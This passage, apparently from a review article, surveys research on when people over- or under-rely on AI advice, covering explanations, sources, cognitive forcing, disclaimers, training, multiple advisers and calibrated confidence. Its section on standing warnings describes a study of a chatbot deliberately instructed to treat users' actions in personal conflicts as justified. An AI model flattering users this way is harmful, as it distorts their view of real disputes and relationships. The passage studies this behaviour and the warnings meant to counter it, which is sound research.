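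When checking is easy, even a poor AI can help. Suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, and a person always recognises whether its answer is right. When it is wrong, she solves the problem herself and is right with probability $h$. Her expected accuracy is then

$$p + (1-p)h.$$

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80% of the time, and together they reach 82%. The formula also shows why catching errors isn't enough when people can't solve the problem themselves. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, the AI was right 60% of the time and people alone 24.6%. People who caught every AI error would have reached about 70%, assuming the puzzles the AI got wrong were no harder for people than the rest.

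The proposal fits the earlier account of why people accept wrong advice, in which checking is worthwhile only if $q \times d \times S > k$. A route drawn through a maze lowers $k$, the effort a check takes, and raises $d$, the chance that the check reveals an error. A fluent argument that a person can't verify does neither. It may also lower $q$, her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, so she checks less than she would have without the argument.

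The same type of explanation can help people check one answer but not another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the rest of the review may still be negative. The outline on our doctor's X-ray is usually more like the highlighted praise. It can show her that the software looked at a real shadow in the lung, but not whether the shadow is pneumonia.

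An outline around a metal clip would show a doctor that the AI's reason was bad, but Fok and Weld argue that such explanations rarely help much because most of an AI's errors have plausible explanations. Even when the reason is bad, the AI's label may be right, so the doctor would still have to read the image herself before rejecting it.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and the AI together outperformed either one alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the five results also come from different tasks than the rest.

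Later experiments only partly fit the proposal. Marusich and colleagues' result fits, because no explanation lets a participant verify from a short list of facts whether a student passed. The LSAT result fits too, since people can compare an argument with the text of the question. The visual puzzle result is harder to account for, because a sentence that states the pattern in the shapes should be easy to compare with the picture, yet the explanations did not raise accuracy. In the earlier version of their preprint, Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to translate sentences into images, which would make the check hard after all. But if researchers estimate the effort of a check only after seeing whether an explanation helped, no result could count against the proposal. To test it properly, researchers would first measure how long people take to check an answer and to solve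 the problem, and then predict which explanations will help.

### Cheap checks that people don't make

People may not check an AI's answer even when checking takes little effort. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with advice from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's wrong answer was yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half.

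Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped people catch errors, but they still accepted most of these answers. The researchers did not vary the contradictions experimentally, so the three questions may also have differed from the other nine in other ways.

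The experiment also tested sources, showing each answer with an explanation, with links to three web pages, with both or with neither. The researchers wrote Theta's answers with GPT-4o and took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the summer of 2024. Theta was right half the time, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. The last column averages the published accuracy for right and wrong advice.

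| Participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, as in the earlier experiments. They also made people less inclined to ask Theta a follow-up question. When its answer was wrong, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation. Sources improved discrimination, because they led people to accept more right advice and less wrong advice. People who saw only the answer accepted wrong advice more often than right advice, probably because the researchers chose questions on which the wrong answer seems more plausible.

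The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% of answers right with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Kim and colleagues make a similar point, but they did not test whether people behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

### How often people open sources

A link can only help people check an answer if they open it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that included sources. People opened at least one source for about 26% of these answers. The rate was 64% in the researchers' earlier interviews, where participants talked through their reasoning, so people may check more often when someone is watching.

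Opening a source was associated with better decisions. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. But people chose whether to open the links, so those who did may already have been more careful or suspicious. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but people who opened them still accepted wrong answers 63% of the time.

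Sources may have helped even people who didn't open them. When Theta was wrong, people who had sources but left them unopened were right slightly more often than people who had no sources (24.2% compared with 19.5%). The difference could be due to chance, or people who prefer not to open links may differ in other ways.

Other studies also find that most people don't open sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were still satisfied, even with Alibaba's chatbot Qwen, whose references were less accurate. In the large experiment *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), adding reference links to AI search results led people to click more and spend more time on them,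 but adding AI explanations led them to click less. Kim and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction. People opened sources for 25.0% of answers with an explanation and 28.2% of answers without one. Explanations may make people feel they no longer need to check.

Ignoring a source can be reasonable. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). Everyone received the same payment however many answers they got right, so they had little reason to check. The low rates of opening sources in these studies therefore don't show how often a doctor or lawyer would open one before an important decision.

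### Sources that don't support the answer

Kim and colleagues' results depend on good sources, which chatbots don't always provide. The researchers cite earlier work in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented sources. They suspect that bad sources could make wrong answers look more trustworthy.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one citation or five, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, perhaps because they found that a citation did not support the answer. But people who already distrusted an answer may also have been more likely to check, as the researchers'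 theory predicts.

The experiment measured trust, not decisions, so we don't know how many people would have acted on a wrong answer because of a random citation. But if only about a quarter of readers open a source, a source that doesn't support the answer could warn those readers while reassuring the rest. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation and using software to find and highlight contradictions so that readers don't have to look for them. They did not test either idea.

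## Do prompts to think first, warnings and training help?

Explanations and sources give people something to check, but many people don't check it. Some designers have therefore tried cognitive forcing, which adds a step to the interface to make people think before they can accept the advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt an expert's first judgment. The doctor's software could do this in three main ways: ask for her own reading before it shows the label, make her wait for the label, or show it only when she clicks a button.

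### The original experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three. People saw photographs of meals and had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar taste, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave correct advice for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

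The analysis covered 199 people. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image, or ask for the suggestion. The table combines these three conditions because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
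| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people did no better overall. They caught more of the AI's errors, but the averages imply that on questions the AI got right, the share of people who found the carbohydrate source fell from roughly 72% to 67%. On questions the AI got wrong, people with cognitive forcing still found the source much less often than people who had no AI.

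It is unclear whether users disliked the extra steps. They rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also reported less trust in the system and less willingness to use it, but overall these drops could be due to chance. Both were statistically significant only among people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

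The same people seemed to benefit most from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of their answers that were fully correct from 2% to 11%, while everyone else had a non-significant rise from 3% to 6%. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. But the groups gained almost equally on the simpler measure of finding the carbohydrate source (from 8% to 29% for the first group and from 9% to 26% for the second), so the evidence for a difference is weak.

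### Tests with language models

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions for people receiving advice from GPT-4o. They divided 400 people into four groups of about 100. Each person answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, and the control group did it too, so the experiment shows what the interventions add to it.

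The control group saw GPT-4o's answer and its reasoning. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to identify the option or finish the calculation themselves.

The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "better" means closer to the true count than the person's own estimate, and any movement towards the advice counts as following it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

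| | LSAT: right advice rejected | LSAT: wrong advice accepted | Jars: better advice not followed | Jars: worse advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 34% | 56% | 9% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 9% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 48% | 38%* | 7% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 42% | 37%* | 33%* | 57%* |

Implicit answers reduced overreliance in both tasks, but in the jar task they also made people ignore far more good advice. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the logic questions but may have had a similar side effect. Only the disclaimer appeared to reduce both overreliance and the tendency to ignore good advice in the logic questions.

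Bo and colleagues score each group by dividing the share of right advice people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted. On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant improvement. The ratio can rise simply because people become more cautious and accept less advice overall. If the control group had kept the same d-prime but accepted only 30% of right advice, it would have accepted about 22% of wrong advice, for a ratio of 1.4. Caution can't explain the disclaimer's result, because acceptance of right advice did not fall. But the result comes from two questions and did not recur with the jars. It is also one of 36 comparisons in the main results, about two of which would look significant by chance if no intervention had any effect.

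None of the interventions significantly improved final accuracy. Across all groups, people answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. Perfect judgment about when to keep their own answer and when to take the AI's would have raised this to 62.1%. That figure looks low. If the advice had been right on a random half of the questions, as the researchers describe, it should be about 68%, so people may have received correct advice less often than intended. On the jars, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it, compared with a best possible 29.0%.

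The interventions also had drawbacks. All three made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. With implicit answers, people spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, while the disclaimer added little time.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether it matters what people are asked to think about. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind part of the plan, and another had to imagine what would happen if the plan's most important step failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

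Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking a what-if question as well may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. But people considered the what-if question more helpful than the one about assumptions, so a company that chose between the two by surveying its users might pick the less effective one.

The benefit of making people start alone also depends on whether they have enough time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use a language model and how long they had. According to *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people in that study showed better critical thinking when they started alone and had enough time. Early access could anchor them to particular information and positions. But the original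 study also found that access from the start could have advantages, so requiring everyone to work alone first may not suit people in a hurry.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether the effects last. Sessions averaged about 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment and an hour in Ghosh and colleagues', and the median in Bo and colleagues' was under ten minutes. A doctor who must enter her own reading before seeing each label might think carefully in her first week but type the first thing that comes to mind by her tenth.

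### Standing warnings

A warning under the chat window that the AI can make mistakes is easy to add. It may prompt people to check more, but it can't help them decide which answers to doubt, because it is the same for every answer.

People may also stop noticing a disclaimer they see repeatedly. For this reason, Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best on new users or in short interactions, but their participants saw only four pieces of advice, too few to test this. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI systems repeat the same standard disclaimer across many kinds of answer, although the effect of a warning depends on its placement, visibility and wording.

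The largest of these experiments on warnings suggests that a label can change what people think of an AI without changing how much the AI influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 2,610 people who had discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first banner said that the chatbot was AI, the second said that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

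Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the conflict.

A small benefit is still possible. With the stronger warnings, the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting. The experiment measured attitudes and intentions in disputes that have no answer key, and it didn't test the usual "can make mistakes" wording, so it doesn't contradict Bo and colleagues' result on logic questions.

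### Training and feedback

Training could in principle teach people when to be careful with AI advice, which a standing warning can't. If the hospital showed the doctor before her first shift that the software often fails on blurred images, she could be more careful with those and rely on it for the rest. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest that such training should describe how a model is likely to behave, because a score of 85% on a standard test means little to an ordinary user. They did not test this proposal.

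General lessons about AI have had mixed results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Puppart and Aru, which found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. They suggest that people who feel they understand a system may rely on it more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Both results can be true, since a student may learn to use a chatbot more deliberately and still fail to recognise a wrong answer.

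People may also need to learn to judge their own ability. The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) links overreliance to misjudging the AI's competence and underreliance to misjudging one's own. It includes experiments on a tutorial that helps people judge their skill at logic, and on an exercise in which people debug an AI that detects fake reviews. On this account, teaching the doctor only about the software's failures would not help if her problem was overconfidence in her own readings.

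Feedback after each case would let her learn on the job. Jones and colleagues' experiments make it the best-supported of these methods, although what people learned carried over only partly to a new question. Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. In Behzad and colleagues' income experiment, people who saw only the AI's predictions were still slightly less accurate than the AI, even though they got feedback on all 40 cases.

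Feedback can teach a person when to doubt an AI only if its errors follow a pattern she can see. Suppose a doctor uses software that is right on 90% of sharp images and 40% of blurred ones. She would probably notice the difference after ten or twenty of each. If the software is right on 95% and 85%, she would need feedback on about 140 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. As AI improves, people will therefore find it harder to learn from experience where it still fails, and a model update may make what they have learned obsolete.

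None of this shows how long the effects of training last, or whether learning where one AI fails helps people judge another. To find out, researchers would need to retest the same people weeks later, on new tasks and without the feedback.

### Advice from several AIs

A second opinion is another way to make people reconsider, and disagreement can point to a doubtful case. *More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment in which 260 people received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three things: people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet their partners again. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that predict by working through a series of yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each tree was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

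Three advisers improved accuracy over one on the income task (from 70.6% to 73.7%) and the dating task (from a median of 64% to 68%), but not significantly on the reoffending task. Five were not significantly better than one on any task. The gain from three doesn't show that people judged advice better, because a majority of three advisers can be more accurate than any one of them. If the advisers' errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time. But the advisers were decision trees built from the same training data, so they probably shared some errors, as several chatbots might.

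The next table shows how often people with three advisers switched to the majority's answer after starting with a different one.

| | Right majority, unanimous | Right majority, split | Wrong majority, unanimous | Wrong majority, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Unanimous advice was much more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong. Following it was often sensible because the AIs were more accurate when they agreed, whereas in the used-car experiment the researchers had made agreement uninformative. But people had little ability to tell when a unanimous panel was wrong.

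With five advisers, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority view on the reoffending and dating tasks, but accuracy still rose after the advice on all three tasks. When the panel split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest people found the disagreement confusing, but they did not assign the splits at random, so the split cases may also have been harder.

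Some participants described feeling pushed by the majority, and the researchers argue that people partly felt social pressure to conform, as they might in a group of humans. But average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and they were significantly related to switching in only one of the nine groups. In a second study, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Most of the effect could come from people treating agreement as evidence. Relying on agreement would still be risky if a company presented five similar models as independent opinions.

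### Slowing people down only when it matters

Whether a forcing step improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of advice that is wrong, $g$ the accuracy people gain on those cases by thinking harder, and $l$ the accuracy they lose on the others by rejecting right advice. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = e\,g - (1-e)\,l.$$

In the meal experiment, $g$ was 19 points and $l$ was roughly 5, so the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI was wrong about 21% of the time. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, forcing would lower their accuracy by almost 4 points with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, and raise it by almost 5 points on a group of doubtful cases where the AI was wrong 40% of the time. The same step can therefore help on some cases and harm on others, though these figures are approximate because the estimate of $l$ comes from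 rounded averages.

Being selective also saves time. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to a day of 100 X-rays, but only ten minutes if it applied to just the 20 most doubtful. People might also take an occasional pause more seriously than a routine one.

Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and perhaps making it stricter for people who are less inclined to think hard. Bo and colleagues similarly mention that disclaimers could appear only when error rates are especially high. The threshold for interrupting people should depend on how harmful an unnecessary interruption is compared with a missed error. A hospital may accept some unnecessary pauses to avoid missing a case of pneumonia, but a writing assistant that interrupted people as often would mostly waste their time.

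A selective interface must still identify the doubtful cases. If it relies on the AI's own confidence, it will not prompt the doctor to pause over the AI's most confident errors. Some researchers are trying to learn from data when to intervene, using information about both the person and the AI.

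## What would it take to calibrate reliance case by case?

An interface can interrupt the doctor over the right images only if it estimates when she should follow the software and when to overrule it. Under Liao's model, she should follow the software whenever it is more likely to be right than she is, but the model treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

When there are two possible readings and she disagrees with the software, exactly one of them is right. Let $p$ be the chance, given everything she can see about this case, that it is the software. If one kind of error is worse than the other, she should follow the software when

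$$p \times C_{\text{keep}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{follow}},$$

where $C_{\text{keep}}$ is the cost of wrongly keeping her own answer and $C_{\text{follow}}$ is the cost of wrongly following the AI. Suppose a missed case of pneumonia does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. If the software's label is "pneumonia" and she thinks the patient is healthy, she should follow it whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the software's label is "healthy" and she suspects pneumonia, she should follow it only above 90%. She should also weigh whether a further check, such as a second X-ray, is worth its cost.

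### How good the signal has to be

Suppose a person has AI advice on 100 cases, 70 easy and 30 hard, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The AI is right on 95% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones, or 80 cases in total. The person is right on 65% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones. She should follow the AI on the easy cases and decide the hard ones herself, which would give 66.5 + 19.5 = 86 right answers.

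To do this, she needs a signal that distinguishes hard cases from easy ones. If the signal sorts a share $s$ of each kind correctly, the expected number of right answers is $59 + 27s$.

| How the cases are divided | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The person decides every case | 65 |
| The AI decides every case | 80 |
| A signal sorts 80% of each kind correctly | 80.6 |
| A signal sorts 90% of each kind correctly | 83.3 |
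| Perfect sorting | 86 |

Each hard case that goes to the person adds 0.2 right answers on average, but each easy case that goes to her by mistake loses 0.3, and there are more than twice as many easy cases. A signal that is right 80% of the time is therefore hardly better than always following the AI, and one that is right less than 78% of the time is worse.

The 80% signal distinguishes right AI answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.70, not far below that of the confidence scores Steyvers and colleagues tested. A designer can get more from a signal of similar quality by flagging fewer cases. Flagging half of the hard cases and only 5% of the easy ones would bring the total to 82. In this example, flagging a group of cases is worthwhile only if more than 60% of them are hard.

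The calculation also assumes several things. Somebody must know that the person is right on 65% of the hard cases, which is more difficult to establish than the AI's accuracy. She must know things the AI doesn't, or she would not outperform it on any group of cases. She must also act on the signal. These figures must still hold after the supplier updates the model, so somebody has to keep collecting feedback.

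### The person's own chance of being right

People often misjudge their own accuracy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the American public whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

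Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1. Experts may differ, since an earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal also worked on, found neglect of the AI but no overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice.

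Software can estimate people's accuracy so that they don't have to judge it themselves. In *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?* (2023), Ma and colleagues used a model of people's decision-making to predict how likely they were to be right on each new case. The interface then either showed this estimate beside the AI's confidence or used both to change how the advice was presented. In an experiment with 293 people, these designs led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone.

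Asking people how sure they are is simpler, but the interface should ask before it shows the AI's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's displayed confidence. This can help an underconfident person who works with a more confident AI, but it will make an overconfident person more overconfident if the AI is more confident still.

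An AI's confidence score can also be perfectly calibrated and still mislead a person who combines it sensibly with her own judgment. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 images a 60% chance of showing pneumonia, and 60 of the patients have it, so the score is calibrated. The doctor leans towards pneumonia on 50 of the images, but only 25 of those patients have it. She leans against it on the other 50, and 35 of those patients have it. She would naturally think pneumonia more likely when she suspects it herself, but on these images it is less likely.

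Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed this problem in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They call confidence scores human-aligned if the outcome never becomes less likely as the person's confidence and the AI's confidence in it rise. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

$$\max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \; P(Y=1 \mid a, h) - P(Y=1 \mid a', h'),$$

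where $Y=1$ means that the patient has pneumonia, and $a$ and $h$ are the AI's and the doctor's confidence that he does. In the example, the error is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A method called multicalibration can reduce it by correcting the AI's score separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. The software would then show 50% when she leans towards pneumonia and 70% when she leans against it.

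The two researchers tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When people first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

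The groups saw different selections of cards, though, so they differed in more than alignment. A fourth group gives a cleaner test because it saw the same selections as the worst-aligned group, but with AI scores corrected by multicalibration. The correction cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and people chose the more likely colour only about 2 points more often. The researchers expect a larger gain from a finer correction with more data. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) continues this work by studying how people learn to make decisions with aligned scores.

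### Evidence that the person and the AI share

To combine her judgment with the software's well, the doctor needs to know how much the two rely on the same evidence, as well as how often each is right. If both base their reading on the same shadow, she learns little from the software's agreement. But she may treat it as an independent second opinion and become more confident. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and it may have happened in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

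In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026, forthcoming at NeurIPS), Kong, Lyu and colleagues model when this does harm. In their model, a person and an AI each have several pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each side's evidence adds up to a number, $\ell_H$ for the person and $\ell_A$ for the AI, which is positive if the evidence favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

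A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A,$$

where $\beta$ is her trust in the AI. With no overlap, a $\beta$ of 1 is ideal, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. With overlap, the sum counts the shared evidence twice.

Suppose a person who is right 76% of the time alone fully trusts an AI that is right 67% of the time, and she already has 90% of the AI's evidence. By the paper's formulas, she would ideally give the AI's evidence about 16% as much weight as her own, which would raise her accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If she gave both equal weight, her accuracy would fall to about 75%.

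At this level of overlap, she and the AI do better together than either would alone only if the AI is right between 74% and 77% of the time. Below that range it doesn't help her, and above it she would do better to let it decide alone. If she had just half of its evidence, they would do better together with any AI that is right up to 82% of the time.

Making an AI more accurate can therefore make a person's decisions worse, but only while the AI is still weaker than she is. The harm is also small, never exceeding one percentage point for a fully trusting person who has 90% of the AI's evidence and is right 76% of the time alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to estimates of a number, and likewise finds that correlation neglect does no harm when there is no overlap.

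Distrust can partly compensate for double-counting. If the person halves her trust, an AI with 90% overlap starts to help her at 71% accuracy instead of 74%. But she then makes worse use of a highly accurate AI that has plenty of new evidence. With 50% overlap, she should let the AI decide alone once its accuracy reaches 80%, instead of 82%. The best level of trust therefore depends on both the AI's accuracy and what it adds to her knowledge.

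This gives developers a reason to train an AI on the cases that people find difficult, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. The news site Infobae reports another suggestion, that an interface could warn users when their reasoning coincides with the AI's and encourage them to consult other sources. To do this, the interface would need information about what evidence the user has already considered. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also mentions correlation neglect, and includes proposals to train people to combine probabilities and to design AI tools around human use.

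### The reported gain of 2.6 points

In a simulation reported in Kong and colleagues' paper, adjusting people's trust raised joint performance by 2.6 percentage points. Infobae describes this as the result of a test, but nobody's trust was actually adjusted.

The researchers used existing data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. They analysed 2,199 answers from 315 people. Each person answered alone and stated their confidence, then answered again after seeing a response from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a small, older model from Meta. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

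For cases where the person and the AI disagreed, Kong and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a rule had chosen between the two answers. The rule used the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, as observed | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule | 87.7% | about 78% |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |

The rule improved on people's decisions by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but did 1.4 points worse than people with Llama, for an average gain of 0.6 points. The gain with GPT-4o came mainly from following the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people, though always following it would have been slightly better still. The researchers suggest that people did better than the rule with Llama because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not.

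The rule also used information that a real interface would lack. To measure the AI's accuracy on each question, the researchers had it answer up to 50 times and compared the answers with the answer key. A hospital can't do this for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

The data provide little information about correlation neglect. The researchers' two methods gave overlaps of 0.07 and 0.48 for GPT-4o, and different estimates of how well people allowed for it. Both sets of results are inconsistent with people ignoring the overlap completely. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight, and at that weight the overlap would have to exceed 86% before a weak AI could make their judgments worse.

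Even that estimate of distrust may be too high, because the model assumes that the AI's response conveys the full strength of its evidence. Participants saw a chatbot's answer but could not tell whether it would have given the same answer 50 times out of 50 or 30 times out of 50, so some of what the model counts as distrust may be a lack of information.

### Choosing when to advise and what to show

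An interface can withhold advice that is likely to mislead people, so that they don't have to weigh every piece of advice correctly. In the example with 100 cases, suppose the person adopts the AI's answer 90% of the time, whether the case is easy or hard, and otherwise keeps her own. She gets 78.5 right if she always sees the advice, and 83.9 if she sees it only on the easy cases, even though she judges it no better. But if the interface decides when to show advice using the signal that sorts 80% of easy cases and 80% of hard cases correctly, she gets only 79. Withholding advice therefore depends on a good signal as much as displaying confidence does.

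In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), Noti and Chen used data on how people had responded to advice to train a policy that predicts when advice will help. In their experiment, people decided better with this selective advice than with advice that followed a fixed rule. McLaughlin and Spiess later tested a similar approach on simulated hiring, with each participant making 25 decisions. According to Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind*, participants who received recommendations only when they were likely to be unsure or wrong were the most accurate, outperforming both those who used an ordinary predictive algorithm and those who had no help.

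A policy can also choose what kind of help to show. Buçinca, whose meal experiment tested cognitive forcing, has since worked with colleagues on a reinforcement learning method that does this. It learns from the results of earlier decisions which kind of support works best in which circumstances. The options include a recommendation, an explanation without a recommendation, and no help. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release about the work, reports experiments with more than 1,000 people in which the method improved joint performance more than any other type of AI support "used today". The experiments can support that claim only for the types of support they included. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the aim as designing AI around how people process its advice.

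Such a policy needs a clear goal. If it learns only from whether the final answer is right, it may end up persuading people to accept whatever a strong AI recommends. That would raise accuracy, but people might learn nothing about when to doubt the AI.

Prediction sets avoid some of these problems by narrowing the person's options. The software might show the doctor three of ten possible diagnoses and ask her to choose among them, instead of recommending one. If the set contains the right diagnosis with probability $c$, and she then picks it with probability $r$, her accuracy is $c \times r$. Suppose she is right 60% of the time when she chooses among all ten. If $c$ is 95% and $r$ is 80%, her accuracy rises to 76%. A smaller set makes her choice easier but is more likely to exclude the right answer, so the designer has to find the best size. The method does little when there are only two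 options, as with our doctor's labels, because narrowing them means choosing for her.

She doesn't have to judge how far to trust the AI, because the size of the set already reflects its uncertainty. But if the set excludes the right answer, she can't choose it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether people should be allowed to choose an option outside the set. Their 2,751 participants did better when they had to stay within it. People who could leave the set presumably did so too often when it contained the right answer.

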